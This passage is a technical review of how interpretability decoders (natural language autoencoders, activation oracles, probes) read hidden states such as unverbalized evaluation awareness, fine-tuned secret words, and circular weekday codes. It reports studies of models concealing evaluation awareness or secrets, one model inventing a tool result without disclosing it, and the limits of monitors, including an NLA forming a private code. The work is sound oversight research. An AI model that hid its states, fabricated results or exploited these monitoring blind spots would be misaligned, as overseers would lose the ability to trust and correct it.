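NLAs have no built-in way to combine tokens, so researchers compare the explanations from different tokens afterwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on the last ten tokens of various texts and found that claims which recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. Looking for repeated claims works well when a state persists. In five conversations where an early version of Opus 4.6 suddenly switched to another language, that language appeared repeatedly in the explanations well before the switch, while other foreign languages almost never did. But researchers who trust only repeated claims will miss true ones that appear at a single token, and some natural states may show up only that way if Goldberg and colleagues are right.

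### Steering evaluation awareness up and down

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also planted evaluation awareness, which they had already measured as a natural state. They computed a vector as the difference between Opus 4.6's activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. They then added or subtracted this vector at every layer while Opus answered questions from six evaluations. On all six, the NLA showed more awareness when they added the vector and less when they subtracted it. These included MMLU and GPQA Diamond, where Opus never said that it suspected a test.

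Subtracting the vector is more informative than adding it, because subtraction weakens a state that Opus formed by itself. On three evaluations where Opus showed awareness without steering, signs of awareness in both its statements and the NLA output declined steadily as the researchers subtracted more of the vector. This suggests that the natural state shares something with the steered one, or at least depends on it.

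But the experiment doesn't compare how easily the NLA reads a planted state and a natural one of equal strength. At the strength used, the vector added at each layer was a tenth as long as a typical activation in the middle of the model. These additions stay in the residual stream, so ten in the same direction would add up to the length of a typical activation. Steering also changed the responses from which the researchers took activations, and the NLA may have been responding partly to the different text. The vector came from a prompt that announced a test, whereas in an ordinary evaluation Opus has to infer from clues that it is being tested. A matched test would keep the text the same, measure the natural state's strength, and plant a vector of that strength at the same tokens and layer.

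Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, labelled the natural state by training Qwen3.5-27B to include a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign shows, for each response, whether the model recognised an evaluation. They built several reading methods on the original model, which had not been trained to use the sign, and applied them to activations from before the sign appeared.

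None of the methods worked reliably. The researchers measured how often each method rated a response with the sign above one without, where guessing would get 50%. An activation oracle that read one token reached 63%, the best linear probe 66% and the Jacobian lens 72%, each a median over four sets of prompts. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is for the best of many versions of the method. With the oracle's training switched off, the best version still reached 58%, so the training had added little.

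All three methods did best at one position, just before the model began its reasoning, and the oracle did poorly almost everywhere else. It might have done better with more tokens, as Bauer and colleagues' oracle did. But the probes and the lens also did poorly at the same positions, so this failure probably isn't specific to decoders that answer in words.

Donnelly and colleagues also steered the model with a direction obtained by contrasting prompts about evaluation with prompts about deployment. On prompts designed to trigger evaluation awareness, adding this direction raised the rate of section signs from 4.8% to 45.7%. But when they used the same direction as a probe on unsteered responses to these prompts, it scored 44%, no better than guessing. On ordinary user conversations, adding the direction raised the rate from 14.8% to 37.5%, while the probe scored 48%. The probe scored 93%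 on a set of reasoning problems, but there the first word of the instructions alone predicted the section sign almost perfectly.

A direction can therefore produce a state even if the natural version of that state doesn't appear along it, at least at the position the researchers read. If so, a decoder that recognises the planted version may fail on the natural one, even though both have the same name. This supports the view that planted vectors are easier targets, and does so more directly than any evidence about their strength, although the experiment tested a linear probe rather than a decoder.

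### Choosing a layer

A state can also be readable at one layer and not at another. In the reward-model audit, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, but NLAs trained two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases and not reward-model bias itself. Earlier researchers had also found no features for reward-model bias at later layers, so the concept had probably faded or changed form there.

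This also weakens the objection that the concept came from the successful NLA's own weights. If recognising a chocolate bias were enough to make an NLA mention the invented study, the later-layer NLAs should have mentioned it too, since they presumably started from the same model. However, differences in training could also have contributed to the different results.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found another sign of layer dependence when Claude was planning a rhyme. At the end of a couplet's first line, an NLA explanation indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to suggest "mouse", turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at that point. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited explanation had no effect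 in Opus, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA was trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The researchers suggest that replacement may have failed in Opus because the plan was at another layer or spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

The best depth for reading activations varies by model. Torrielli and colleagues compared three depths for reading secret words, and the most accurate was a quarter of the way through Gemma-2-9B but three quarters of the way through Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. They could identify the most accurate depth because they already knew the secret words.

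Reading several layers at once could make the choice of layer less important. Bauer and colleagues compared oracles for Qwen3-8B on a set of tests where 0 means chance. From a starting average of about 0.24, moving from layer 18 to layer 22 raised the score by 0.025, and reading layers 21 to 25 together raised it by 0.05. The largest gains were on tasks that compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The improvements are modest, and the researchers say most of the benefit comes from picking a good single layer. Adjacent layers also share much of their content, so reading five of them wouldn't necessarily help with a concept that is present only much earlier. Bauer and colleagues suggest feeding in every layer as a next step.

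*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests something close to that. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model is doing in its ordinary role as an assistant. The observer is the same network, so at every layer it can use everything that attention makes available from earlier tokens. On tests for behaviours such as sycophancy, lying and cheating on coding tasks, it ranked cases correctly 91% of the time on average, compared with 80% for an activation oracle.

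Much of that difference may come from something other than layers, because the observer also sees the conversation and was trained on questions about this particular assistant. An outside model that read only the transcript scored 83%, better than the oracle. Training doesn't explain everything, though, since two larger models trained on the observer's data scored only 68% and 65%. Sharing the assistant's weights therefore seems to help, but the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from access to more layers.

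Spreading a state over the features of one activation seems to hurt decoding the least, although no experiment has varied this alone. Spreading it over tokens does hurt decoders that read only one token, and oracles can recover some of the loss by reading dozens. The effect of spreading it over layers is harder to judge, because pooling adjacent layers helps only a little and researchers have barely tested pooling distant ones. Tests with planted vectors will tend to miss the problems with tokens and layers, because experimenters know where they planted the vector and can read the activations there.

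## Weaker states present alongside stronger ones

Even at the right token and layer, a decoder receives a state mixed with everything else the target model represents there. A model's suspicion that its user is lying might be a small part of an activation that mostly represents the topic, language and format of the conversation. Experimenters often plant a concept strongly enough to make it one of the activation's largest components, so their results don't show whether a decoder would report a weaker state such as this suspicion.

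A decoder could miss the suspicion because stronger features interfere with the reading, or because its training did little to encourage reports of such weak states.

### Interference in a linear readout

Take the earlier model of an activation, h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ + r, and let every feature vector have length 1. A simple probe that reads feature 1 along its own direction gets

a₁·h = z₁ + [z₂(a₁·a₂) + … + zₘ(a₁·aₘ)] + a₁·r

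The first term is the strength the probe should measure. The bracket comes from other active features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular to a₁. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls this second term cross-talk.

Activations in Gemma3-27B have d = 5,376 dimensions. Two random directions in that many dimensions have a cosine of about 1/√d ≈ 0.014, positive or negative. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical total is

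√100 × 0.014 ≈ 0.14

A state with strength 0.1 therefore gives a reading of 0.1, plus or minus 0.14. Given one activation with the state and one without, the probe would rank them correctly only about 70% of the time. A state with strength 4 gives a reading of 4, plus or minus the same 0.14, and the probe would practically never miss it. (Strength 4 here means four times an ordinary feature. It isn't the same as α = 4, which multiplies a whole concept vector.)

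Naming the state is harder than checking for it. Among 10,000 inactive features, the highest reading would typically be about 0.5 by chance, so a state at 0.1 would not stand out. Among 20 candidates, the highest chance reading would be about 0.25. A weaker state can therefore stand out on a shorter list, which may be partly why oracles do better when they choose from a list.

These figures assume random directions, which trained models don't have. The concept vectors for Gemma3-27B have cosines about twenty times larger than random ones. If 100 active features overlapped that much, the noise would be about 2.8, too high for this probe to read even features at strength 1. Training can also reduce interference, for instance by placing features that rarely occur together in opposite directions and keeping those that often occur together from overlapping. The noise figure of 0.14 illustrates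 the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real model.

### Why interference is not an absolute limit

A nonlinear decoder can do much better than a fixed probe. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* demonstrates this with two features that share a single dimension:

h = f₁ − f₂

Each of the two features is on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance, however small p is. A decoder that treats positive values as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2 makes a mistake only when both are on. This decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 99% when p is 1%.

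The decoder fails when both features are on, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is on. If strengths can vary, and feature 1 is active at 1 and feature 2 at 0.3, then h is 0.7. The decoder outputs a slightly weak feature 1 and misses feature 2. No decoder could do better from h alone, because feature 1 at strength 0.7 with feature 2 off would give the same value.

In many dimensions such collisions should be rarer, and a decoder has more options, such as applying a threshold. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that on-off features can be recovered as long as the total interference stays below the margin between on and off, even if some wrong readings aren't small. In the example with 100 features, the noise of 0.14 rarely reaches 0.5, so a threshold there would get nearly all the full-strength features right. But it would discard the state at 0.1 along with the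 noise.

To recover the weaker state, a decoder must identify the strong features, subtract them, and examine what is left. Sparse optimization, which looks for a small set of features that adds up to the activation, has a similar effect. If the feature directions are suitable and the features account for the whole activation, it recovers every active feature exactly, including very weak ones. Ignoring constant factors, exact recovery takes about k·log(m/k) dimensions for k active features out of m. For 100 active features out of a million, that is about 900 dimensions, whereas a single linear map needs something like k², or 10,000. Gemma's 5,376 dimensions lie between the two.

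Real activations do have a remainder, though. Suppose it makes up 20% of the squared length and points in a random direction. In the running example, it would add noise of about 0.07 to the reading of the weak state, even if the 100 strong features were subtracted perfectly. The probe would then rank the two activations correctly about 85% of the time, up from 70% but still far from reliable.

A language-model decoder could learn to subtract strong features step by step across its dozens of layers. It could also use what it has learned about which features tend to occur together. It is not known whether real decoders do either.

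### What an NLA gains by mentioning a weak state

An NLA that can detect a weak state may still not mention it, because its verbalizer earns reward for helping the reconstructor. Take an activation of length 1 in which the state contributes a perpendicular part of length s = 0.1. If the explanation omits the state and the reconstruction therefore lacks it, the squared error grows by

s² = 0.01

A state with 10% of the activation's length has 1% of its squared length, so omitting it would add an error of 0.01. NLAs with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained. If the variance is 0.5, this is an error of 0.1–0.2, ten to twenty times the error from omitting the state. Omitting a planted concept with 48% of the squared length, as in the earlier estimate for Gemma at α = 4, would add an error of 0.48, which is more than the NLA's usual total error.

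Explanations are also limited in length. Bazzani and Mossing capped theirs at 150 tokens, so a sentence about a weak state displaces one about something else. Rare states are at a further disadvantage because training included few examples of them. The main training run covered 500 batches of 256 activations, or 128,000 in total, so a state that occurs in one activation out of 10,000 would have come up about 13 times.

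If this incentive matters, long training should make large components easier to decode and do little for small ones, or even make them harder to decode. Bazzani and Mossing's results fit that prediction. With long training, mentions of planted concepts kept increasing, while mentions of plausible methods for solving maths problems declined. The NLA never trained on planted vectors, but those in the test were large components, as long as the median activation at the layer where the researchers added them.

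However, the verbalizer may still mention a weak state even if omitting it would make the reconstruction only slightly worse. The warm start trains the verbalizer to list whatever helps predict the next words, regardless of how much variance it explains. Mentioning a weak state can also help to reconstruct stronger features that usually accompany it. For instance, if a model represents the user as a doctor, the word "doctor" also gives the reconstructor information about the conversation's vocabulary and tone.

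The argument also applies much less to activation oracles. If an oracle is trained on a question about a weak state, it will answer wrongly if it ignores that state, however little of the activation the state takes up. But an oracle can also use the question to invent an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a target model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle confidently gave an unrelated rationale about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of their questions also shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

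### Diluting a state on purpose

Bazzani and Mossing come closest to varying a state's relative strength in an experiment. NLAs take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, so they tried averaging the activations over a window of tokens and explaining the average. Averaging dilutes any state present at only one token.

For models that hide a secret word, the word appeared in the NLA's explanations far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, and it appeared steadily less often as the averaging window grew. Averaging had the opposite effect when Qwen3-8B invented a result because a tool was broken and didn't disclose that it had done so. Explanations from any token in the invented passage were about equally likely to suggest that the result was made up, and averaging made this more likely until the window extended beyond the passage.

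They then trained another NLA partly on averaged activations. With wide windows, its output mentioned secret words and planted concepts more often than that of an NLA that hadn't trained on averages. Both received the same kind of input, so the averages must still have contained some of the diluted information that was missing from the ordinary NLA's output. This is fairly good evidence that an NLA's ability to detect weak states depends on its training as well as on interference.

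### True themes and false details

NLA explanations describe a text's topic more accurately than its details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims from the explanations for Opus 4.6 and check them against the text. Claims about themes, such as the claim that a text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about particular names or quotations. False claims were usually still related to the text. In the Korean example, the NLA named a specific historical source that the text didn't include.

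They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy. The second suggests that a verbalizer can earn reward for a claim that is false but close to the truth. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty probably helps the reconstructor get close to the right activation.

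Bazzani and Mossing give an example of what happens when such misses are penalised in training. The text announced an event by a Korean language programme and mentioned Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA correctly described a university event about Korean but placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. An NLA penalised for false claims throughout training described an "academic event or presentation announcement" and named no university. The penalty seems to have removed the false details without adding the true ones. Explanations also became vaguer in general, so Bazzani and Mossing applied the penalty only in a short final phase.

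Themes may be strong states and details weak ones, but nobody has measured their strength in these activations. Decoders might also get details wrong more often because a specific claim can be wrong in more ways than a general one.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises a more basic doubt about the reward. The researchers started training one NLA from deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an NLA that started from plausible guesses, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Presumably, training had produced a private code between the two halves of the NLA, in which "dogs" could stand for baking. When training started from plausible guesses, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6%.

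If an NLA can be wrong about a text's main subject and still reconstruct the activation, reconstruction can hardly guarantee that a claim about a weak state is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the Claude NLAs' explanations, or translating them into French, reduced the FVE only slightly. This rules out codes that depend on exact wording, but not one that consistently swaps one subject for another, because a paraphrase keeps the substituted subject. However, the rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during training, so they don't seem to drift in the same way.

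### Maths problems solved without written reasoning

A model that answers a maths problem immediately must do any intermediate steps in its activations. These steps are probably a small part of an activation that also represents the format, the subject and the expectation of a numerical answer. Researchers used about 900 competition problems for school students to test whether the open NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B reveal these steps. They read the activation at the last token before the answer.

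The table shows how often the explanations for two of the models contained the model's own answer, on the 123 easiest problems. An explanation "singled out" an answer if a reader could tell from it, with reasonable confidence, that the model would give that answer.

| Target model and answer | Answer mentioned | Answer singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, correct | 84% | 42% |
| Gemma, wrong | 47% | 0% |
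| Llama, correct | 78% | 44% |
| Llama, wrong | 38% | 10% |

Explanations often gave several numbers similar prominence, which is why the second column is so much lower. About three quarters of the explanations for Gemma's correct answers at least hinted at relevant reasoning, but only 16% looked even roughly like a worked solution. For the problem of counting an octagon's diagonals, the explanation gave the general formula n(n − 3)/2 and the answer, 20, but no intermediate values.

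Some of this may not be due to the decoder, because Gemma may not have computed its answer by the layer that the NLA reads. A linear probe at that layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer no better than always guessing "1", though the probe had little training data. A probe at the last layer was right about 80% of the time.

The researchers also tested how well the NLAs distinguish small variations by changing only the price in a problem about how many cans of soup one can buy for a dollar. For all three models, the average activation across these variants was closer to the true activation than the NLA's reconstruction was, so the NLAs' FVE within this set would be below 0. With Qwen, the average was closer even across entirely different problems.

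A large reconstruction error doesn't necessarily hide a small difference, however. If the reconstructions always miss the same part of the activation, that error cancels out when two of them are compared. Gemma's NLA responded to the change in price, Llama's responded weakly, and Qwen's apparently didn't respond. The reconstruction arithmetic can therefore show that training gives an NLA little incentive to report a detail, but not that the NLA can't detect it.

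Even the successes are hard to interpret. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation explanations from the problem statements, without any activations. A single imitation was usually worse than a real explanation, but the best of ten let the reconstructor do as well as it did with a real one. An NLA could therefore get its score by guessing the problem and a likely solution. Guessing would also work better for correct answers than for wrong ones, which matches the pattern in the table.

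### Adding and subtracting words

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs respond sensibly to sums and differences of activations. They used analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq". If activations for words combine linearly, then

h(Greece) + h(Baghdad) − h(Athens)

should point towards Iraq. They built about 30,000 such combinations from 905 words for each of four open models, gave the results to the models' NLAs, and checked which of the words appeared in the explanations.

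For activations taken at the words themselves, the target (Iraq, in this example) appeared in the explanations 80–87% of the time. The first added word (Greece) appeared 27–34% of the time and the second (Baghdad) 45–78%. The subtracted word almost never appeared.

An NLA might name Iraq only because Baghdad is associated with it. To test this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues selected the analogies in which explanations of the second added word alone never mentioned the target. Explanations of the combined vector still named the target 77–82% of the time. Among explanations that mentioned neither added word, 91–95% named the target.

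So an NLA can read a vector built from several others, even though it was trained only on ordinary activations. But those vectors merge into a single concept, so this doesn't test whether an NLA can read two states side by side. Baghdad probably appears more often because subtracting Athens removes much of what is Greek about Greece, while nothing removes Baghdad. Athens was subtracted at full strength, so a good explanation of the sum shouldn't mention it, and its absence doesn't show that NLAs miss weak states.

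### Subtracting the stronger content

Subtraction can also bring out a weak state by removing whatever covers it. If fine-tuning has given a model a secret, a researcher can run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and take

Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's mostly cancels topic, language and format, which are nearly the same in both. Suppose the original activation has length 1, and fine-tuning adds a secret-word component of length 0.1 and other changes of length 0.3, all perpendicular. The secret word's share of the squared length rises from about 1% before subtraction to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%, afterwards. The NLA rescales the difference, Δ, to its usual input length, so Δ's small size doesn't matter.

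Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied this to models that hide one of 20 secret words, using prompts unrelated to secrets. The explanations named the word at some token position for most of the models. The best positions were before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. At each of these, the NLA named a given model's word either almost always or almost never, because the activation there doesn't depend on what the user writes. Within the user's message, success rates were mostly below 30% but varied less across models. In these figures, success means that at least one of four explanations named the word.

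The NLAs produced the word "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for all the models, so finding either word in their output is weak evidence.

Subtraction has not clearly worked better than reading the fine-tuned activation directly. With the untrained Qwen2.5-7B NLA, a single explanation of a difference named the secret word 9.2% of the time on seven test models, averaged over all positions. Torrielli and colleagues found the word in 14–27% of explanations without subtraction, but the comparison is only rough because they used different words, prompts and positions. NLAs are not trained on differences, which may offset some of the benefit of a cleaner signal.

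Further training supports this explanation. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the Qwen NLA on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. Its success rate then rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on models with words it hadn't trained on, and it rarely named another model's word. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

The results without subtraction also count against a strong version of the incentive argument. On neutral prompts, fine-tuning moved the activations by a squared distance equal to 9–18% of their normal variance, depending on the model, and the secret word can account for only part of that. If the shifts in Torrielli and colleagues' models were about as small, their NLAs named the word even though omitting it would have added less error than the 20–40% of variance NLAs usually leave unexplained. On prompts about the secret-word game, though, the shifts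 were 26–72%, so the state may have been stronger than this in their tests.

One pattern in the differences looks like a stronger state hiding a weaker one. Fine-tuning had taught the models a secret word and also taught them to conceal something, and explanations sometimes reflected the concealment with words such as "hint" or "secret". For three of the four models, explanations tended to reveal the word and the concealment at different positions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that, because explanations are short, one concept may "crowd out the other" when it dominates the difference. The two states may also just be strong at different tokens. When training made the Qwen NLA name the secret word more often, concealment vocabulary became 9 percentage points less common on average, but with Gemma both increased.

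An agent reading a decoder's output can also overlook a weak state that the decoder has reported. In another test, an agent used NLA explanations to work out what kind of harmful advice a model had learned to give. The explanations nearly always opened with a label for the genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and only sometimes mentioned the harmful domain, in passing. The agent mistook the recurring labels for the main finding. It averaged 2.67 out of 5 with NLA explanations, compared with 3.18 with an activation oracle and 1.80 with only conversations with the models.

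The information left after subtracting a reference activation depends on the reference. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) stored statements such as "I can't stand jazz music" as differences from a reference activation and later added them back to the model. When the reference was the opposite statement, the model recalled the dislike. When the reference was a set of alternatives, or nothing was subtracted, the concept survived but the model recalled the dislike as a liking. The experiment didn't involve a decoder, but a decoder that reads such a difference could make the same mistake.

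Natural states in an ordinary model usually have no reference to compare them with. If a model represents its user as possibly dishonest, for example, there is no earlier copy of the model without that representation. A researcher could write a matched prompt in which the user is plainly honest, but would already have to suspect what the model represents. Concept vectors are made in much the same way, so the result would be closer to a planted vector than to the original activation.

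### Several concepts planted at once

A direct test would be to plant two or more concepts at unequal strengths and check whether a decoder identifies the weaker one. No published experiment appears to do this, although a few come close, each omitting an essential part of the test.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* combined two concept vectors in one test, which injected A − B and B − A. But the two vectors always had the same multiplier and opposite signs, and the test measured whether the model noticed anything, not whether it could name both concepts.

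*Did I See It or Think It?* showed an image-and-text model a picture of an object while injecting a vector for the same object. The model reported seeing the object in 87–99% of cases. It reported both seeing and thinking of it in only 9–13% of answers after injection at layer 33, and in about 1% at layer 37. One source evidently dominated the reports, but since both carried the same concept, it is unclear whether the model lost the weaker signal or treated the two as one.

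The Qwen3-8B copy that hid both "leaf" and "moon" is the closest example of this for a trained decoder. The original oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf". "Leaf" may have been the weaker state, or the oracle may have been biased towards "moon" regardless of how strongly the copy represented each word. Nobody controlled or measured those strengths.

Planting several vectors at once causes complications that planting one doesn't. When researchers added three directions unrelated to maths to a model at the same time, its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 92% to 4%. Accuracy stayed high when they kept the activation's length fixed, made the directions perpendicular and injected them only through attention. A decoder's failure on activations from the impaired model would be weak evidence about how well it reads natural states.

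The decoder's rescaling is another complication, because the decoder receives only the activation's direction. Suppose a researcher plants concept B at α = 1 in Gemma3-27B, using the earlier estimates of 4,664 for the length of the concept vector and 19,400 for the activation. B then has about 5.5% of the squared length. Planting a perpendicular concept A at α = 4 as well makes the whole activation longer, which reduces B's share to 2.9% even though B itself is unchanged. B would therefore become harder to read even if A caused no confusion.

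Every experiment with a planted concept already includes a weaker state of sorts, the model's representation of the text it was processing. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, α = 4 means that the planted vector is four times as long as a typical activation. If the vector is perpendicular to the original activation, it makes up 16/17 of the squared length of their sum, and the original activation makes up the remaining 6% or so. Researchers generally check whether a decoder's output names the planted concept. They could also check how much of the original text the same output describes.

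## Circular and other nonlinear codes

A state that the target model encodes nonlinearly could also be hard to decode, even when nothing stronger is present. Researchers have studied one nonlinear code in detail, in which models represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

### How researchers found the circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. For example, a location splits into latitude and longitude, which vary independently, and "breed of dog" splits into one feature per breed. A point on a circle doesn't split in either way, because each coordinate restricts the values the other can take.

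Engels and colleagues searched with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries contain only single directions. An autoencoder can still approximate a circle by using several similar directions for different parts of it. The researchers therefore grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the shapes the points formed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that autoencoders generally cover curved structures with many local and partly redundant features.

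Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The GPT-2 circles for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. Few of the other high-ranking groups were interpretable. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

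They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and seven intervals gave 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve intervals gave 144 month prompts. Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday prompts and 143 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

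To change the starting day inside Mistral and Llama, the researchers trained a probe that maps the activation at that day's token to a point on a circle:

day k → (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

They replaced this point with the point for a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the model's answer towards the one for the new day almost as well as replacing the entire activation did. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle. The answer depended on the angle, which is good evidence that the model reads the starting day from the angle.

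### Adding in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate August's point halfway around the circle, which would also give the answer.

The sum appears at layer 18 of 32, at the last token of the question. When Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activation that holds it into an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It never answered with a month. Copying in the other direction made the model turn the result of an addition into a month. In 63% of the cases where the model had answered a month question incorrectly, the copied state still gave the correct sum, so many of its errors must have come from converting the sum into a month.

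In that layer, 28 neurons (about 0.2%) do most of the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others cut it only to 86%.

These neurons use circles too, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead of 7 or 12. On the circle with period 10, 4 and 14 share a point, and the other circles help tell them apart. The calendar circle for the starting month is present at that month's token throughout the model. At the last token, probes couldn't reliably find a calendar circle for the answer until layers 22–25.

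This narrows the earlier finding without contradicting it. Engels and colleagues showed that models read the starting day from a circle, but did not show that they calculate by moving around it. The base-10 mechanism has been found in only one model, on questions that require addition.

It also shows how a researcher could underrate a decoder. If a decoder reads the activation at layer 18 and answers "14", a grader expecting "February" would mark it wrong, even though the reading is accurate.

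### Seven spokes instead of a ring

If the circle is a continuous code, the points between two days should also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and found that moving an activation along it shifted the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, which also seemed to support a continuous code. But the data were seven separate clusters, as the interpretability company Goodfire notes in its summary of the work, and the curve between them was interpolated.

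Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested the points between days on the ring, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation around the ring at layer 2, the model's later activations and output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. The change was smooth only when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, as the earlier study had done.

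Next, they checked whether an activation's position between two days on the circle gives the time of day. 99.8% of the variation among average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, the hour shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of about the same size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time of day by at most about a minute. An equally large push along a separate direction for time changed it by one to two hours.

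The most relevant experiment for decoders concerns uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They combined five levels of confidence with all 21 pairs of days, both naming orders and 32 sentence endings, for a total of 6,720 prompts. They read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

When uncertainty was evenly split between Monday and Wednesday, activations formed two clusters, one in Monday's direction and one in Wednesday's, rather than falling near Tuesday as they would if uncertainty moved them along the ring. An even split moved activations towards the centre, from an average of 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius for days two apart, but did not turn them towards the other day. When the prompt favoured the other day, 76–95% of activations lined up with that day. Five other ways of expressing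 uncertainty gave the same pattern, although the clusters for neighbouring days were too close together to separate clearly.

These results support a geometry of seven spokes, in which each day has its own direction and the directions are arranged in calendar order around a centre. Distance from the centre reflects how strongly the text indicates that day. This geometry is closer than a continuous ring to the simplest linear account, in which a feature has a direction and a strength. The main difference from that account is that the seven directions overlap heavily, because they lie mostly in one plane.

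The evidence from uncertainty and time of day is stronger than the evidence from the steps. In Llama, later activations were 3.7 times as sensitive to small movements along the ring at points between days as at the days themselves, but the ratio was only 1.12 when averaged over all directions. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern appeared only along the ring, with a ratio of 1.34. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. Activations for a quantity such as colour might be spread along the whole curve.

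The uncertainty experiment also reads only one token, the full stop. A model that must later choose a day can still attend to both names, so it may combine them at another token. A decoder reading the full stop might name one candidate and miss the other.

### What a circle hides

A circular arrangement doesn't by itself hide the day. Assume that the seven days are equally spaced, 51.4 degrees apart, on a circle of radius 1. A decoder can compute one linear score for each day by measuring how far the activation extends in that day's direction, then choose the highest:

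score for day k = x·cos(2πk/7) + y·sin(2πk/7)

Here x and y are the activation's coordinates in the plane. The table shows the scores for two ordinary days and for an equal mixture of Monday and Wednesday.

| Activation | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
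| Half Monday, half Wednesday | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.39 | −0.14 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.14 |

Each of the seven days gets the highest score when it is the true day, so seven linear scores are enough to read the day, even though no single direction measures it. A probe for a single day also works, because a threshold between 0.62 and 1 separates that day from the rest.

Arranging the days in a circle makes them easier to confuse. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, whereas they would be 1.41 apart if each day had its own perpendicular direction, so the circle tolerates only about 60% as much noise before one day is mistaken for the next.

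Some questions about the day are harder for a decoder to answer than which day it is. Saturday and Sunday are next to each other on the circle, so a straight line can separate them from the other days. But no straight line can separate Tuesday and Thursday, the days that begin with T, from the rest, because Wednesday is between them. A decoder could still tell whether the day begins with T by identifying the day first.

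The average activations that Gupta and colleagues computed for the seven days span six dimensions, while this drawing shows only two. In principle, a linear readout can therefore separate any group of days from the rest, but this may be difficult in practice if some of the six dimensions carry only small differences.

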